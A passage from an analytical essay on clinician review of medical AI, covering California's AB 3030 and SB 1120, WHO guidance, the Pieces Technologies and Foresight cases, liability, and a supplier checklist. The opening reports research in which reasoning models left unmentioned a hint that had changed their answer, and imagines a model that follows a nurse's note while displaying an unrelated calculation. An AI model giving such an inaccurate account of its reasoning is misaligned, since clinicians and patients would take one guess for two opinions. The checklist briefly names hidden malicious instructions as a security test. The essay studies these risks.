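The last row matters because models often leave out what influenced them. Researchers at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at an answer (*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues, 2025). When the hint had evidently changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old and the hints were artificial, so the rates may not apply to current medical tools. But a similar failure could happen in a hospital. For example, a nurse might write "probably fine to repeat" in the notes, and the model might follow the nurse but show a calculation from the label instead. The pharmacist would then count the nurse's guess and the model's answer as two separate opinions, though the second came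 from the first.

One reply is that the law concerns the basis for the recommendation, which may differ from its cause. A pharmacist checks a colleague's advice against the facts and the label, without examining the colleague's brain or education. If the facts and the label support a model's advice, the patient can safely follow it, even if the model learned the limit from a forum.

This reply works well for the Tylenol question because the justification is short and complete, but much less well when a model ranks pneumonia above a blood clot after weighing forty details. Even if every detail on the screen is true, a clinician can't tell whether the model weighted them sensibly or ignored a detail that points the other way. To judge the ranking, the clinician has to work through the case independently. This is a real check, but it takes far longer than reading a paragraph, and the information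 on the screen helps little.

A clinician can review the basis for some of a closed model's answers, but not all of them. Suppliers could find out which types of question allow this review by giving clinicians a mix of right and wrong recommendations, each with its displayed basis and the usual time to decide. If clinicians reject most of the wrong recommendations for one type of question but few for another, the supplier has a good case for the exemption only for the first type. For the second, it should have to prove accuracy directly, as device makers do.

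### California and the WHO

Under two California laws that took effect in January 2025, legal obligations depend on clinician review. One of them, AB 3030, requires a clinic that uses generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters to include a notice that AI generated the message and instructions for reaching a human. The clinic needs neither if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message.

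This exemption makes some sense, because a provider who has really reviewed a message adopts it as their own, and patients will stop reading the notices if every message carries one. But the law sets no minimum standard for a review. A clinic that wants to avoid the notice can have a nurse approve hundreds of drafts without reading them carefully, and the patients who most need a warning will get none. A clinic that hasn't measured how many errors its reviewers catch would do better to include the notice anyway.

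The other law, SB 1120, covers insurers. Software may help process requests for care and may approve them on its own, but only a licensed physician or another professional competent in the clinical issue may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A person must therefore make any decision that could wrongly deprive a patient of treatment, and that decision must take account of the individual patient's history and circumstances. State regulators may inspect the software.

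A physician's name on a denial doesn't prove that the physician considered the case. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, with the help of a program simpler than a language model. Cigna disputed the report. A regulator can test for sign-off without review by comparing the time stamps with the length of the records.

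The World Health Organization's 2024 guidance on large multi-modal models, which isn't binding, warns about automation bias. It recommends that independent third parties audit models after release when providers deploy them at large scale, and that results be published with a breakdown by type of user, such as by age or disability. These recommendations call for evidence about the system as a whole, and clinicians' sign-offs can't substitute for it, however many there are.

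### Pieces Technologies and a rate nobody could check

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals software that summarised patients' conditions and treatment. At least four major Texas hospitals gave it patient data in real time. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The Texas Attorney General investigated under the state's consumer protection law and concluded that this and similar figures were likely inaccurate and might have deceived the hospitals.

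The two sides settled in September 2024. Pieces paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing. It agreed that if it advertised such figures, it would explain what they meant and how it had calculated them, or have an independent auditor assess them. It also agreed to tell customers about known or foreseeable harmful uses. The company stood by its figure, and the settlement didn't establish the true rate.

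Hospital staff had been reading these summaries, but their experience couldn't have confirmed the claim. By the 3/p rule, supporting a severe-error rate below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries with no severe errors. A doctor who read 20 a day for 250 days a year would need 60 years to read that many, and would have to catch every severe error.

The rate also depends heavily on what counts as "severe." In the scribe census, changing the standard more than tripled the share of notes with an error. A hospital that receives an impressive rate should therefore first ask for the definition. Texas could pursue the case under ordinary rules against deceptive claims, without a special AI law.

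### Foresight and data collected for another purpose

Foresight raises the opposite problem, because critics objected to its training data rather than the accuracy of its output. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained the model on de-identified records of about 57 million people in England to predict what might happen next to a patient's health. The records never left the secure NHS system where the researchers worked.

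GPs had supplied some of the records for research on COVID-19. In 2025 the joint IT committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners objected that nobody had consulted it about using the records to train an AI model. NHS England paused the use of the data that June. The project's defenders could point out that its pilot work was limited to COVID-19, but critics could answer that a model which learns to predict every kind of illness serves a much broader purpose than GPs had agreed to.

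Both positions are arguable, and no clinician could settle the matter by reading Foresight's predictions. Strong security and de-identification didn't settle it either, because permission is a separate requirement. The part of Article 10 on the original purpose of data collection addresses this problem.

The case also matters to hospitals that buy models, because a company can't easily remove what a model learned from a disputed record, even after deleting the record from its database. In 2021 and 2022 the US Federal Trade Commission made two companies, Everalbum and WW International, delete algorithms they had built with improperly obtained personal data. A hospital that depends on a model built this way could lose it at short notice, even if its clinicians are satisfied with it.

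### Who answers for a mistake?

In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) argue that the duty to review shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. They describe an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag may lead to needless care. Overriding it means extra documentation and explanation, as well as liability for a delayed cancer diagnosis if the tool turns out to be right.

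Suppose, for illustration, that the doctor is right in 95 of 100 such disagreements. Always accepting the flag would cause 95 unnecessary biopsies, for which hardly anyone would sue, while always overriding it would delay five cancer diagnoses, any of which could end in court. A doctor who wants to avoid blame will accept the flag against their own judgement, so the threat of liability can weaken the independence that the review depends on.

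Toro-Tobon and colleagues also somewhat overstate the guidance when they write that the FDA, the EU and the WHO all recommend that clinicians approve outputs before anyone acts on them. The EU's Article 14 leaves room for other kinds of oversight, and the FDA's criterion is whether a clinician can review the basis for an output. But hospitals often do have clinicians approve every output, and the criticism of that practice is strong, because clinicians can't inspect the training data, often can't see the source, and missed many of the model's errors in the studies described earlier.

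Somebody still has to answer for each patient's care. A patient needs a person who can examine them, explain the decision and change it the same day, long before any lawsuit against a supplier is over. A licensing board can discipline a physician but not a model. If a developer, a hospital and a committee share responsibility, each may assume that another has checked.

The reply justifies having a named professional, but not making that professional the guarantor of the software. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite work arguing that oversight is meaningful only if clinicians have the knowledge, mental space, authority and opportunity to intervene. It seems fair to hold people responsible for what they could control. If a dose contradicts the label on the pharmacist's screen, the pharmacist should answer for approving it. The hospital should answer for a workload that left the pharmacist ten seconds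 to check each draft, and the supplier should answer for an update it didn't announce or information its software didn't show.

European law is moving some way towards this. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was negligent. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect when technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove. The WHO has also suggested considering no-fault compensation funds, which would pay patients without requiring proof of fault.

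Contracts can undo this division in practice. A supplier may say in its terms that the clinician is responsible for verifying all output, then provide neither the sources nor the time to do so. A hospital shouldn't accept such a clause unless the supplier can demonstrate that clinicians working at normal speed can verify the output.

### What a hospital should ask a supplier for

A supplier that builds on another company's model may not have all of this evidence. The hospital should then have the supplier state in writing what it doesn't know, which is more useful than a general assurance, and decide whether the hospital's own tests can make up for the missing evidence.

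| Ask for | What to check |
|---|---|
| The intended use and regulatory status | Whether the supplier claims an exemption, for which functions, and whether the hospital's planned use fits |
| A list of data sources, with the legal basis and original purpose for each | Whether patients' records came from a project with a narrower purpose |
| The de-identification report | Who did it, by which method, and whether anyone tried to re-identify patients |
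| Patient numbers and error rates by age, sex, ethnicity and language | Whether groups that the hospital treats often are missing or too small to judge |
| Accuracy results, with definitions and raw counts | What counted as a serious error, who chose the cases, and how many errors the graders were likely to miss |
| Results from repeated runs and reworded questions | Whether clinicians judged the differences, or only software did |
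| A test of clinicians reviewing wrong outputs | Whether they had the same screen, sources and time as the hospital's staff will have |
| Security tests by outsiders | Whether these included malicious instructions hidden in notes or web pages |
| Terms for the hospital's own data | Where the data go, who keeps them, and whether the supplier may train on them |
| A change plan | Notice before updates, including those to the underlying model, time to test, and a way back to the old version |
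| Incident and recall history | Whether it covers other customers, and how quickly the supplier told them |
| Access to logs and a right to audit | Whether the logs record the version, the input, the draft and the clinician's edits, and how long they last |
| Liability terms | Whether the supplier accepts responsibility for defects that a clinician couldn't have seen |
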